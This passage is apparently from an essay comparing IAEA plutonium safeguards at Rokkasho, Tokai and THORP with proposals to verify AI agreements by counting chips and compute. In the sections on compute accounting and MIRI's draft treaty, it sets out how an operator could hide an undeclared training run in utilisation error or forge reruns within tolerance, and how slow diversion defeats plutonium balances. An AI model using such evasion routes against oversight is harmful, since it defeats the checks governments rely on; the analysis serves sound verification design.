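Whether 40 kg matters depends on how much plutonium a bomb needs. The IAEA's significant quantity, 8 kg, allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Some critics think 8 kg is too high because a skilled designer could build a bomb with less.

The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb. It assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and it leaves out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The agency's traditional timeliness goals, which set how quickly inspectors should detect a sudden diversion, are roughly based on these estimates.

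| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxide | 1 month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

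The one-month detection goal for separated plutonium is longer than the conversion time. A state that had everything else ready could finish the plutonium parts before the next monthly check, so the goal offers less warning than it seems to.

### A measurement error of 80 kg

At full capacity, Rokkasho would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the *Study on Japan's Nuclear Materials* and Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002). WISE International estimates about 9 tonnes. Greenpeace and WISE campaign against the plant, but a simple calculation supports the 8-tonne figure. Spent fuel from ordinary power reactors is roughly 1% plutonium, and the plant would process 800 tonnes of it a year.

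For a plant of this type, the IAEA expects the yearly balance to have a standard deviation, or typical error, of 1%, which here is 80 kg. The 1% comes from operating experience in the 1970s, and the IAEA regards it as achievable in normal operation. The expected figure is 0.2% for enrichment plants and 25% for waste stores.

The IAEA therefore has to decide how large a MUF should trigger an alarm. With a threshold of 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year when nothing is missing. But a true loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to reduce the apparent loss as to increase it. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the true loss has to be another 1.65 standard deviations higher, or about 3.3 in total. That is 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

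The multiplier depends on how many mistakes of each kind the IAEA will tolerate. The agency generally prefers a false alarm rate of about 1%, and its highest standard detection probability for sampling is 90%. Those values give a multiplier of about 3.6, so the loss has to reach 289 kg. If the operator halved the measurement error, the threshold under the original assumptions would still be 132 kg, more than 16 significant quantities.

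The yearly balance can barely detect the loss of a single significant quantity. With an error of 80 kg and a false alarm rate of 5%, taking one significant quantity (8 kg) raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. Greenpeace warned in 2002 that diverting tens of kilograms a year would go undetected, and the arithmetic supports this for the yearly accounts. Ehinger and Johnson also say that everyone recognised from the start that measurements at Rokkasho would not be sensitive enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity.

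This is mainly a problem of scale, because the error grows with the amount of plutonium passing through while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. If a plant separated 240 kg a year and its accounts had the same 1% accuracy, inspectors could reliably detect a loss as small as about 8 kg.

### More frequent balances, cameras and seals

At Rokkasho, inspectors check the material in process about every ten days, in addition to a yearly check. Ehinger and Johnson explain that a monthly check would have needed more samples at once than the plant's automatic sampling system could draw. More frequent checks need fewer samples each time.

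They also make a sudden loss easier to see. If the plant ran steadily all year, it would have about 36 short balances, each covering some 220 kg of plutonium. The error in each would be about 2 kg (80 ÷ 36) if the year's 80 kg error came entirely from a constant bias in the instruments, or about 13 kg (80 ÷ √36) if it were all random. Multiplying by 3.3 gives a detectable loss of between 7 and 44 kg instead of 264 kg. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because the operator also has to estimate how much plutonium is in the separation columns and the evaporator at each cut-off time. It built scale models of both to make these estimates.

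Someone could still get past these checks by stealing slowly. Taking 8 kg over a year means removing only about 220 g in each ten-day period, far less than a ten-day balance could detect. Adding the 36 results together doesn't help, because each period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock. These cancel out, leaving the yearly balance with its 80 kg error.

The IAEA therefore also watches the routes by which plutonium could leave. Rokkasho has more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras, which between them cover most of the path from arriving fuel to finished powder:

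- **Storage ponds:** Twelve cameras watch the spent fuel from above, and six underwater cameras check that transport casks leave empty. Detectors in the unloading canals record neutrons and gamma rays, which show whether an assembly is moving in or out. Used reactor hardware gives off gamma rays but no neutrons, so an operator could not easily pass off fuel as scrap.
- **Chopped-up cladding:** Plutonium left in the metal is hard to measure directly, so instruments count neutrons from curium, another element in spent fuel. Inspectors then work out the plutonium from the ratio of the two elements in the dissolved fuel.
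- **Waste:** Similar instruments measure the glass blocks that contain the most radioactive waste. The balance of fast and slow neutrons shows whether a container holds glass or liquid, from which a state could more easily recover plutonium.

If inspectors measure a container, seal it and later find the seal intact, they don't need to measure it again. Cameras and seals together give inspectors continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material has been since they last verified it.

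Inspectors also compare how the plant runs with the operator's description. They identified just under 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels as relevant to safeguards, and fully inspected three rounds of calibration for the most important ones. They can take samples at short notice and send them to an on-site laboratory, which the IAEA and Japan have run jointly since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. Even with this equipment, Ehinger and Johnson consider well-trained inspectors observing the plant to be the most valuable resource.

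These measures make the 80 kg error harder to exploit, though they do not reduce it. Someone who wants to take plutonium must get past the cameras and detectors as well as hide the loss in the accounts. It is hard to measure how much protection this adds. Statisticians can calculate the chance that a balance will show a loss, but nobody has a comparable formula for the chance that a state will find a pipe the inspectors overlooked.

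### How many containers to open

Hiding a loss in the measurement error leaves the accounts honest. A state could also falsify them, for example by recording containers as full after emptying them. To detect this, inspectors open some of the containers and compare the contents with the records. They rarely have time to open all of them, so the IAEA uses a formula to decide how many to check:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

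Here *N* is the number of containers, β is the risk the IAEA will accept of missing the diversion, and *d* is the fewest containers a thief could empty to get the amount in question.

Suppose a store has 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each. To collect 8 kg, a thief has to empty at least four, so *d* is 4. If the IAEA accepts a 10% chance of missing the theft, β is 0.1 and n = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 43.8, which rounds up to 44. The exact probability of missing all four empty containers is 9.4% with a random sample of 44 and just over 10% with a sample of 43.

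Inspectors can open far fewer containers if the IAEA accepts a higher risk of missing the empty ones. They need to open 16 for a 50% chance of detection and only six for a 20% chance. The IAEA uses all three detection levels. The number also grows with the size of the store. With 1,000 containers, inspectors would have to open 438 to have a 90% chance of finding four empty ones, which is a strong reason to use seals.

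A thief could instead take smaller amounts from more containers. Removing half the contents of eight containers also yields 8 kg. Inspectors then need to open only 26 containers, but they must be able to tell a half-full container from a full one. If the thief takes 80 g from each of the 100 containers, every container will be short, but by only 4%, so inspectors will need a precise measurement to detect the loss. The IAEA therefore divides its sample among methods of different precision and uses the most expensive method on the fewest containers.

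The method works because stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short. The inspectors know how many containers there are and what each should contain, so they can calculate the minimum number that would be short after such a theft. Evaluators who test an AI model's behaviour also work from samples, but they have no fixed set of situations to draw from and no minimum number of failures to look for.

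### Tokai and THORP

Tokai, Japan's earlier and smaller reprocessing plant, could handle about 100 tonnes of fuel a year and came under safeguards in the late 1970s. When it was running, an IAEA inspector was on duty every shift. According to WISE International, the plant separated 6.9 tonnes of plutonium. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the plant had accumulated a shortfall of 206 kg over about 25 years. This was 3% of the plutonium separated, or nearly 26 significant quantities.

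By April the government had cut the figure to 59 kg. It attributed most of the difference to plutonium that had gone into liquid waste or stayed on the fuel cladding, and to radioactive decay. Plutonium accounts include decay because one isotope, plutonium-241, turns into americium with a half-life of 14.35 years, so a stock of it shrinks by nearly 5% a year.

The remaining 59 kg is ambiguous. Tokai separated an average of 276 kg a year, so a 1% error would be less than 3 kg in a typical year. If the errors were the same every year, they would add up to 69 kg over 25 years, so 59 kg would be unremarkable. If they were random, they would partly cancel and leave an expected error of about 14 kg, so 59 kg would be surprising. Ehinger and Johnson give some reason to expect constant errors, since studies at Tokai found that reactor operators' estimates of the plutonium in their fuel had biases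 specific to each type of reactor. No evidence has emerged that anyone took plutonium from the plant.

A loss can build up in this way without any single year looking alarming. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, published by CNIC, a Tokyo group critical of nuclear power, pointed out that the yearly MUF in its tables was below one significant quantity but that the total could exceed it over several years. The IAEA keeps a running total, but its methods at Tokai were slow to develop. It began studying frequent balances there in 1978 and introduced them only in 1991. This was partly because it had had little or no say in the plant's design, and in 1987 it drew up a list of 28 improvements.

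Material really had gone missing at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England. In April 2005, staff sent a camera into a sealed cell and found about 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel on the floor, containing around 20 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, which is 20 significant quantities. A pipe had broken, probably after leaking since the summer of 2004. The steel-lined cell held all the liquid, and nobody was hurt.

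The operator's inquiry found that the accounts had shown a discrepancy as early as August 2004, but the staff running the plant did not find the leak until the nuclear accounting staff pressed them about the discrepancy eight months later. The inquiry blamed a design error and a complacent culture. The accounts showed that material was missing but could not show where it had gone, and eight months is far too long when the goal is one month. An inspectorate needs someone who must investigate an unexplained figure promptly, however many innocent explanations there might be.

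### No quantity of safety to balance

An AI inspectorate cannot keep accounts of safety in this way, because the terms of the equation (opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock) have no meaning for safety.

Because mass is conserved, the gap in the THORP accounts was a reason to look for a leak. A model's safety is not conserved, so no similar balance can show when some of it is lost. For example, if a developer retrains a chatbot to answer more medical questions, it may also become more willing to answer questions about poisons.

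Mass also adds up, so two lots of 4 kg always make 8 kg, but two AI systems that are safe separately may be dangerous together. One might write convincing fraudulent emails but have no way to send them, while the other sends whatever text it receives. An inspectorate that certified each system on its own would know little about the danger of combining them.

A model's failure rate, unlike the mass of plutonium, depends on how evaluators test the model. Two teams that ask different questions may get very different rates, and each rate may be accurate for the questions that team asked.

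AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA's 8 kg figure. People can argue that the figure is too high, but they agree that it is a quantity of plutonium. Some proposals instead count the computation used to train a model, which can be added up and which inspectors could check, but this measures the work that went into a model, not its safety.

Critics raised some of these points soon after OpenAI proposed its international authority. Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, argued in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and that states would not act together until they agreed on what the threat was. Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, which summarises his article, reports his further objection that AI is intangible and so hard to safeguard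 in the way nuclear material is.

Stewart's demand for agreement about the threat applies to accountancy because inspectors cannot choose what to measure until they know which harm they are trying to prevent. The significant quantity exists because governments agreed that the danger was a bomb, and physicists could then estimate how much material a bomb takes. But governments could require verified AI without agreeing on every path to disaster. They could start with one harm they all recognise, such as AI helping people make nerve agents, and write the safety specification for that.

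Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis make the technical objection more fully in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), written for Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute. They point out that nuclear weapons need special materials that give off measurable signatures, so inspectors can find tiny traces and expose secret work. AI is general-purpose software, and they conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for it. They are right about safety itself, for the reasons above. But their conclusion is too broad if it covers everything an inspectorate might want to check, because the computers that train and run large models are physical objects.

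As an alternative, they suggest a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, audits and risk assessments. Drug regulation suggests that a regulator does not need something to weigh. A drug's safety is not conserved, and it does not add up, since two safe drugs can be dangerous in combination, but regulators still license drugs on the evidence of trials. That is a good precedent for judging an AI system, though a national regulator does not have to verify what happens in a rival country's laboratories.

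Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, whereas the same AI system might help one person find a new drug and another make a neurotoxin. They cite reprocessing as one of two steps that have no peaceful purpose. Rokkasho is a counterexample, since Japan built it to recycle fuel for power reactors, and the plutonium it would produce could also go into a bomb. The technology itself therefore doesn't separate the two uses, and inspectors have to do so by tracking the plutonium. The need for tracking makes their contrast with AI stronger in one respect, because tracking a model's weights would not show whether a user was asking about medicines or poisons.

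A good reply to the critics is that the IAEA also relies on evidence other than measurement. Carlson and colleagues describe safeguards as including measures both to quantify material and to assess whether a state's nuclear activities are peaceful. The agency treats deterrence, one of its main aims, as essentially impossible to quantify. The accounts at Rokkasho could not reveal the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, so confidence that none is missing depends heavily on cameras, design checks and inspectors' observations. The IAEA already combines several kinds of imperfect evidence into an argument, which is close to what a safety case requires.

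This reply shows that governments can accept an inspectorate's judgement when the numbers are not enough. But that judgement still concerns where plutonium is, and the other evidence at Rokkasho addresses the same question as the accounts. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, noted that verifying declared material remained the foundation of safeguards even after crises in Iraq, North Korea and Iran had shifted attention to secret plants. Cameras can cover the plant's doors and inspectors can trace its pipes because there are a finite number of each. Someone writing a safety case for an AI system has to argue that no dangerous use has been overlooked, without a similar finite set of places to check.

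At least one rule from Rokkasho would transfer well. Neither the operator nor the Japanese government should normally see the IAEA's results before the operator has declared its own, because they could influence the declaration. An AI agreement could likewise require developers to submit their test results before seeing the inspectorate's. The IAEA also uses the differences between the operator's values and its own to look for systematic falsification. If both sides ran the same tests, an AI inspectorate could do the same, and ask for an explanation if a developer's figures were consistently better than the inspectorate's.

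## Counting chips and computation in place of uranium

Even if inspectors cannot measure a model's safety, they can count the chips that developers use to train and run it. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" therefore tend to put AI chips in the place of uranium and plutonium. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), AI chips and nuclear materials are both dual-use, need heavy investment, can be counted and come from a concentrated supply chain.

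*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how few companies that supply chain depends on. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI far beyond human ability. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, mostly with a production process that probably only two or three plants can run. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the specialised memory that AI chips need.

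Large sites are also hard to hide. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a site of that size and could probably find one with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

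Chips are better suited to counting than the other ingredients of AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND that had not been formally peer reviewed, compares chips with five of these. Data and algorithms take up almost no space. Electricity and water have so many other uses that inspectors would have to look into activities unrelated to AI. Skilled researchers are few, but they also do other work, and many people can learn what they know. Only chips are both specialised and bulky, though unlike plutonium they emit no radiation that could reveal smuggling at a border.

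### Four claims about a state's chips

Baker and colleagues built their scheme on the IAEA's practice of checking that a state's declarations are correct and also that they are complete. Owners and users of large groups of chips would declare what they own and what they run on it, and inspectors would then check four claims:

- The declared work is what the operator says it is. If the operator declares that it trained a certain model on certain data, it really did.
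- The declared work follows the rules. The model has passed the required tests, for example.
- The declared sites did no other large-scale work.
- No large groups of chips exist outside the declared sites.

"Large-scale" computation here means the amount that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. A cheater will target whichever claim inspectors check least well, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest check.

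Compute accounting mainly addresses the third claim. Inspectors estimate how much computation a site did and check that declared, permitted work explains nearly all of it. This resembles material accountancy, with chips and running time in place of plutonium, but it does little to detect undeclared sites. For those sites, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Tracing is much easier for new chips than for the millions already sold.

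### Baker and colleagues' six layers

The working paper describes six ways of checking the claims, which it calls layers. Any one of them, if it worked fully, would cover all four claims, so using several would provide backup.

One layer of verification is inside the chips. A feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software, which could keep a signed log of the code, data and models the chip has processed. This would give inspectors a more complete view than any other method. But the people under inspection own the chips, and hardware security has a poor record. Individual researchers on small budgets have broken the protections of leading companies. A flaw found after manufacture might be impossible to repair, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that chip mechanisms able to resist a capable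 state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of no significant progress since.

Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors would check the sample for traffic that the declared work could not have produced. Some taps could be added to existing equipment, but capturing all the traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware, some of which sits in the same package as the chip. The work is at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust. The gateway would supply raw evidence of what the chips did, but it would not cover undeclared chips.

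Analogue sensors outside the chips would measure properties such as power use and temperature. Inspectors would use the readings to estimate a site's total computation, and rerun random samples of the declared work on trusted computers to check that it is genuine. Researchers still have to work out how to turn the readings into reliable totals. Accurate totals may require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

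The remaining three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would reward and protect employees who report violations. Inspectors would interview staff, who may struggle to keep a false story consistent, and national intelligence agencies would continue to spy. Large AI projects involve many potential informants. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees make regular visits of equal length to an office secured by the inspectors, so that the employer cannot tell who has talked.

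States could start using the three personnel layers soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that picks a small, loyal team and watches it closely. These layers may also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until substantial research has been done. Funding for that research has been small, with donors granting $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices. An agreement signed in the near future would therefore depend more on informants and spies than on accounting for chips and computation, whereas the IAEA started with accounting for nuclear material and added other information later.

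According to MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 overview of verification methods, inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras almost immediately with current technology. Chips could also report their own location by timing signals to several distant servers, but current protections would not stop a well-resourced attacker from faking the location.

### The chip articles of MIRI's draft agreement

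Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rules to governments, while Scher and colleagues set out rules in a draft agreement led by the United States and China. The draft leaves many of the checking methods to annexes and a technical body. Because Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence, their draft restricts training much more tightly than a verified-AI requirement would.

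| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, inspectors' written approval, listed techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training above 10^23 FLOP of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The ban starts below the amount of computation developers were already using to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Developers have released the weights of many of these models, so the draft cannot stop people from running them. The last row of the table is meant to stop people from improving them much.

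Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. States would have 120 days to find these groups, move them if necessary and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. They would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would stay in the register until inspectors had certified its destruction, so a state could not simply claim that missing chips had broken. Monitoring would begin at the factories, so that new chips are recorded before anyone can divert them.

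The limit of 16 fits the training thresholds. At half their top speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do training that should have been reported, but could not realistically do training that the draft prohibits.

Inspection of declared sites would be continuous, whereas the IAEA's routine inspections have a yearly limit. The methods would include resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning declared work to check that the declaration was true. Article VII of the version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that inspired the draft, would have the inspectorate do the reruns at its own facility, which would require sending it code and data that companies guard closely. Military and intelligence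 data centres would get less intrusive checks but no exemption, which avoids the gap left by paragraph 14 of the 1972 safeguards agreement.

If inspectors' methods cannot show that a site's chips are doing only permitted work, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is a crude way to deal with the immaturity of Baker and colleagues' technical layers, and it would be extremely expensive because, with present technology, it could apply to a great many sites.

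The draft also gives inspectors a power that the IAEA lacks. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, had approved it in writing. They would examine the code and data and check that every technique was on an approved list. The technical body could then pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. This comes closer to licensing than any other text modelled on arms control, but inspectors would approve only the amount of computation and the method, and the developer would not have to show that the model was safe. The United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, just as they can veto Security Council action on a referral.

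### A training run hidden in a large site

Take a site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about the speed of an H100. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so suppose that they do 35% of what they could. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the site performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

An undeclared training run of 10^25 FLOP would be about 3.7% of that, or a little over three days' work for the whole site.

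The yearly plutonium accounts at Rokkasho have a typical error of 1%, and inspectors can reliably notice a loss only if it is at least about 3.3 times the error. If they could measure a site's total computation equally well, they would reliably notice an undeclared run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP or more, which is just enough to detect the run in the example. A run of 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, would be 0.37% of the total and would usually go undetected. With an error of 10%, even a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP could go unnoticed.

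Inspectors probably could not match the plutonium figure, at least at first. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilisation, the share of its top speed it achieves, ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the programmers' skill. They expect significant error even after careful modelling.

The simplest of the three accounting methods compares the hours that chips ran, which inspectors can count fairly easily, with the hours the declared work should have taken. The site in the example ran for 216 million chip-hours. At 35% utilisation, a chip does 1.26 × 10^18 FLOP an hour, so the hidden run leaves a gap of about 8 million chip-hours. But if the engineers had raised the actual utilisation to 36.3% without the inspectors knowing, they could have fitted in the same run without leaving a gap.

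The error can also make an honest operator look guilty. If inspectors assume 35% and the site achieves only 30%, its declared work will account for only 86% of its chip-hours, leaving a gap of 31 million chip-hours, nearly four times what the hidden run would leave. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help inefficient operators improve, though between rivals this would mean handing over technology.

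In another method, inspectors estimate computation by multiplying the energy the chips used by the number of operations they expect per unit of energy. That ratio changes with the type of arithmetic, the amount of memory traffic and the cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, it found that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, and this variation alone is larger than the typical error at Rokkasho. The remaining method compares the detailed pattern of power use or network traffic with what the declared work should produce. It might expose the hidden run even when the totals balance, unless the operator can make one kind of work look like another.

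Inspectors would do better against an operator who covers the hidden run by inventing declared work. In the example, 3.7% of the declarations would then be false. If inspectors picked 62 equal-sized pieces of declared work at random and reran them, they would have a 90% chance of picking at least one false piece. The reasoning is the same as for opening containers of plutonium, but the method works only if a rerun reveals that a piece is false. Two correct runs of the same program can differ slightly, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, and operators may learn to forge results that fall within that tolerance. Operators can remove most of the variation between runs by recording the program's random choices and using whole-number arithmetic.

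Reruns, however, do not detect work that the operator never declared and hid in the utilisation error. Inspectors also cannot recount computation afterwards, because it leaves no stock. If a sensor was off for a week in March, no measurement in April can recover what the chips did. With plutonium, the IAEA can ask for a new inventory if the books do not balance, because the material should still be there.

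### Scarcity and the shrinking threshold

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, American specialists in technology and defence policy, argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips cannot take the place of uranium, because no input to AI is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to catch up with Western manufacturers in time. Better algorithms also reduce the need for chips, and people can copy knowledge without limit.

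Part of this contrast is too strong. Uranium ore is fairly common, but a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which a state has to produce in large industrial plants. Nuclear knowledge also spreads, as when Pakistan built its enrichment plant with designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. Nuclear material is scarce mainly because the plants are hard to build and hide, as are advanced chip factories.

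The point about algorithms is harder to answer, because the amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling, while the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, eight kilograms, will still be about enough for a bomb in fifty years. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed falls to a third of its previous level each year. Progress is also uneven, since Ho and colleagues attribute a 7.2-fold saving to a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models. The trend comes from past data and may have changed. In its 2026 overview, MIRI says that algorithmic progress is speeding up and counts this among the main obstacles to verification.

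If the threefold yearly fall continued, the MIRI draft's thresholds would soon stop working:

| Years after the agreement | Computation needed to match a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at the start | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 9 days |

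A few months later, a run that nobody has to report would be enough to produce a model that at first required a prohibited run. The hidden run at the large site would also shrink, from 3.7% of the site's output to 1.2% after a year and 0.4% after two, while newer and larger sites would increase the total output. An inspectorate would have to improve its measurements threefold every year to keep detecting a model of the same ability.

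The draft has two defences. The technical body's director can lower the thresholds at once if a delay would be dangerous, but after thirty days the change needs the approval of both the United States and China. The draft would also ban research that makes training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but consider it necessary, because otherwise governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. The ban would extend the agreement from hardware to research ideas, which inspectors cannot count.

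A lower threshold also brings more equipment under inspection, because the threshold determines which chips inspectors must track. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) defines a compute threshold as the amount above which a violation becomes possible. Its analysis covers specialised AI chips but not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. Leaving these out is reasonable while the threshold is high, but becomes a gap once the threshold is low enough for a few consumer machines to reach.

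The drafters of a FLOP threshold have to choose a starting value even if the threshold can change later, and AI has no natural one. Horowitz and Kahn point out that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even an old and crude weapon changes the state's position in the world. The value of AI, by contrast, rises gradually with performance. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

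Horowitz and Kahn would rather rely on bodies such as aviation and telecommunications standards organisations. Defenders of chip counting can reply that control can be useful without being permanent. In 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still describes a supply chain concentrated enough to offer natural points of control. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argue that US export controls can help shape the development of frontier AI, which would be hard to believe if buyers could easily get equivalent chips elsewhere. But governments cannot yet be sure where all the chips go after they are sold, and Avellar and Grunewald say the controls need reliable ways of checking where chips are, who uses them and for what. They propose methods that could be in place within about a year.

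Cloud companies could help verify an agreement, since they know who rents their chips. Some authors compare them to banks, which report suspicious customers. A company or an army that runs its own data centre has no such intermediary, so inspectors would have to go there.

Baker and colleagues think verification should focus on the most advanced models, so that governments learn what a new ability can do and prepare defences before it spreads. They do not claim that counting chips can keep an ability out of reach for good. On their view, the time governments have to prepare depends on how fast the cost of computation falls. If in four years everyone could train today's most advanced model on a small cluster, governments would have four years to prepare for it.

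### Computation and safety

A verified-AI requirement governs deployment, which is harder to monitor through chips than training is. With the methods of 2025, training needs far more communication between chips than inference (running a finished model), so inspectors could use slow network connections to confine a site to inference. They would still not know which model the site was running or what its users were asking. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is doing nothing dangerous.

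A model that took months to train on thousands of chips might do serious harm when deployed on a few dozen. Baker and colleagues leave such small deployments mostly out of scope. Their sensors could not distinguish them from measurement error, and whistleblowers might not help either, because so few people would be involved. Only records from the chips or from complete network taps might reveal these deployments, and neither is ready.

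Where inspectors can see the work, the second of the four claims, that declared work follows the rules, is the one that bears on safety. Baker and colleagues suggest how trusted computers could run agreed tests on a declared model without exposing its weights. The reruns that confirm the training could also help show that the tested model is the one in use. But Baker and colleagues take the tests as given. They warn that a limit on training computation or a required test score may not capture what governments want, such as preventing harmful abilities, and they treat writing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem. According to MIRI's overview, AI models' abilities are still growing faster in 2026 than evaluators' capacity to test them.

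Scher and colleagues write that they would have preferred to limit training by what the resulting model can do. They count FLOP because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Two models trained at the same site with 10^25 FLOP each can differ completely in what they will help a user do, yet the site's accounts would be identical. An inspectorate with perfect accounts would know how much computation went into a model, and perhaps which program and data produced it, but it would need other evidence that the model is safe.

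## Iraq in 1991 and what inspectors may see

Developers hold most of the other evidence about a model's safety, so an agreement has to specify how much of it inspectors may see. In 1991 the IAEA had to reconsider how much its own inspectors should be allowed to see, after learning that Iraq had worked towards a bomb for years while its declared nuclear material passed inspection.

### Enrichment work beside the inspected reactors

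Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Twice a year, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne, who led one of the inspection teams that went to Iraq after the Gulf War, wrote in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site.

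In other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi physicists spent the 1980s developing machines to enrich uranium. Their main method used calutrons, which separate the lighter uranium-235 from uranium-238 by bending a beam of uranium ions with a strong magnet. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then abandoned them. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992), who had both served on the inspection teams, consider it a major error that intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all overlooked the method.

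In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare all its weapons-usable material and authorised the IAEA to search for any it left out. Iraq at first denied having any such material. The first team arrived in May and quickly accounted for most of the fuel that had been under safeguards before the war. Iraqi staff had buried some of it in farmland during the bombing, and they readily showed the inspectors where.

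The team also visited Tarmiya, a site north of Baghdad where Iraq claimed to make transformers. It had a 175-megawatt substation and many identical electrical cabinets, which did not fit that explanation. After the inspectors left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha. An engineer who had fled the country described a huge calutron project, and veterans of the American wartime programme studied the team's photographs of Tarmiya.

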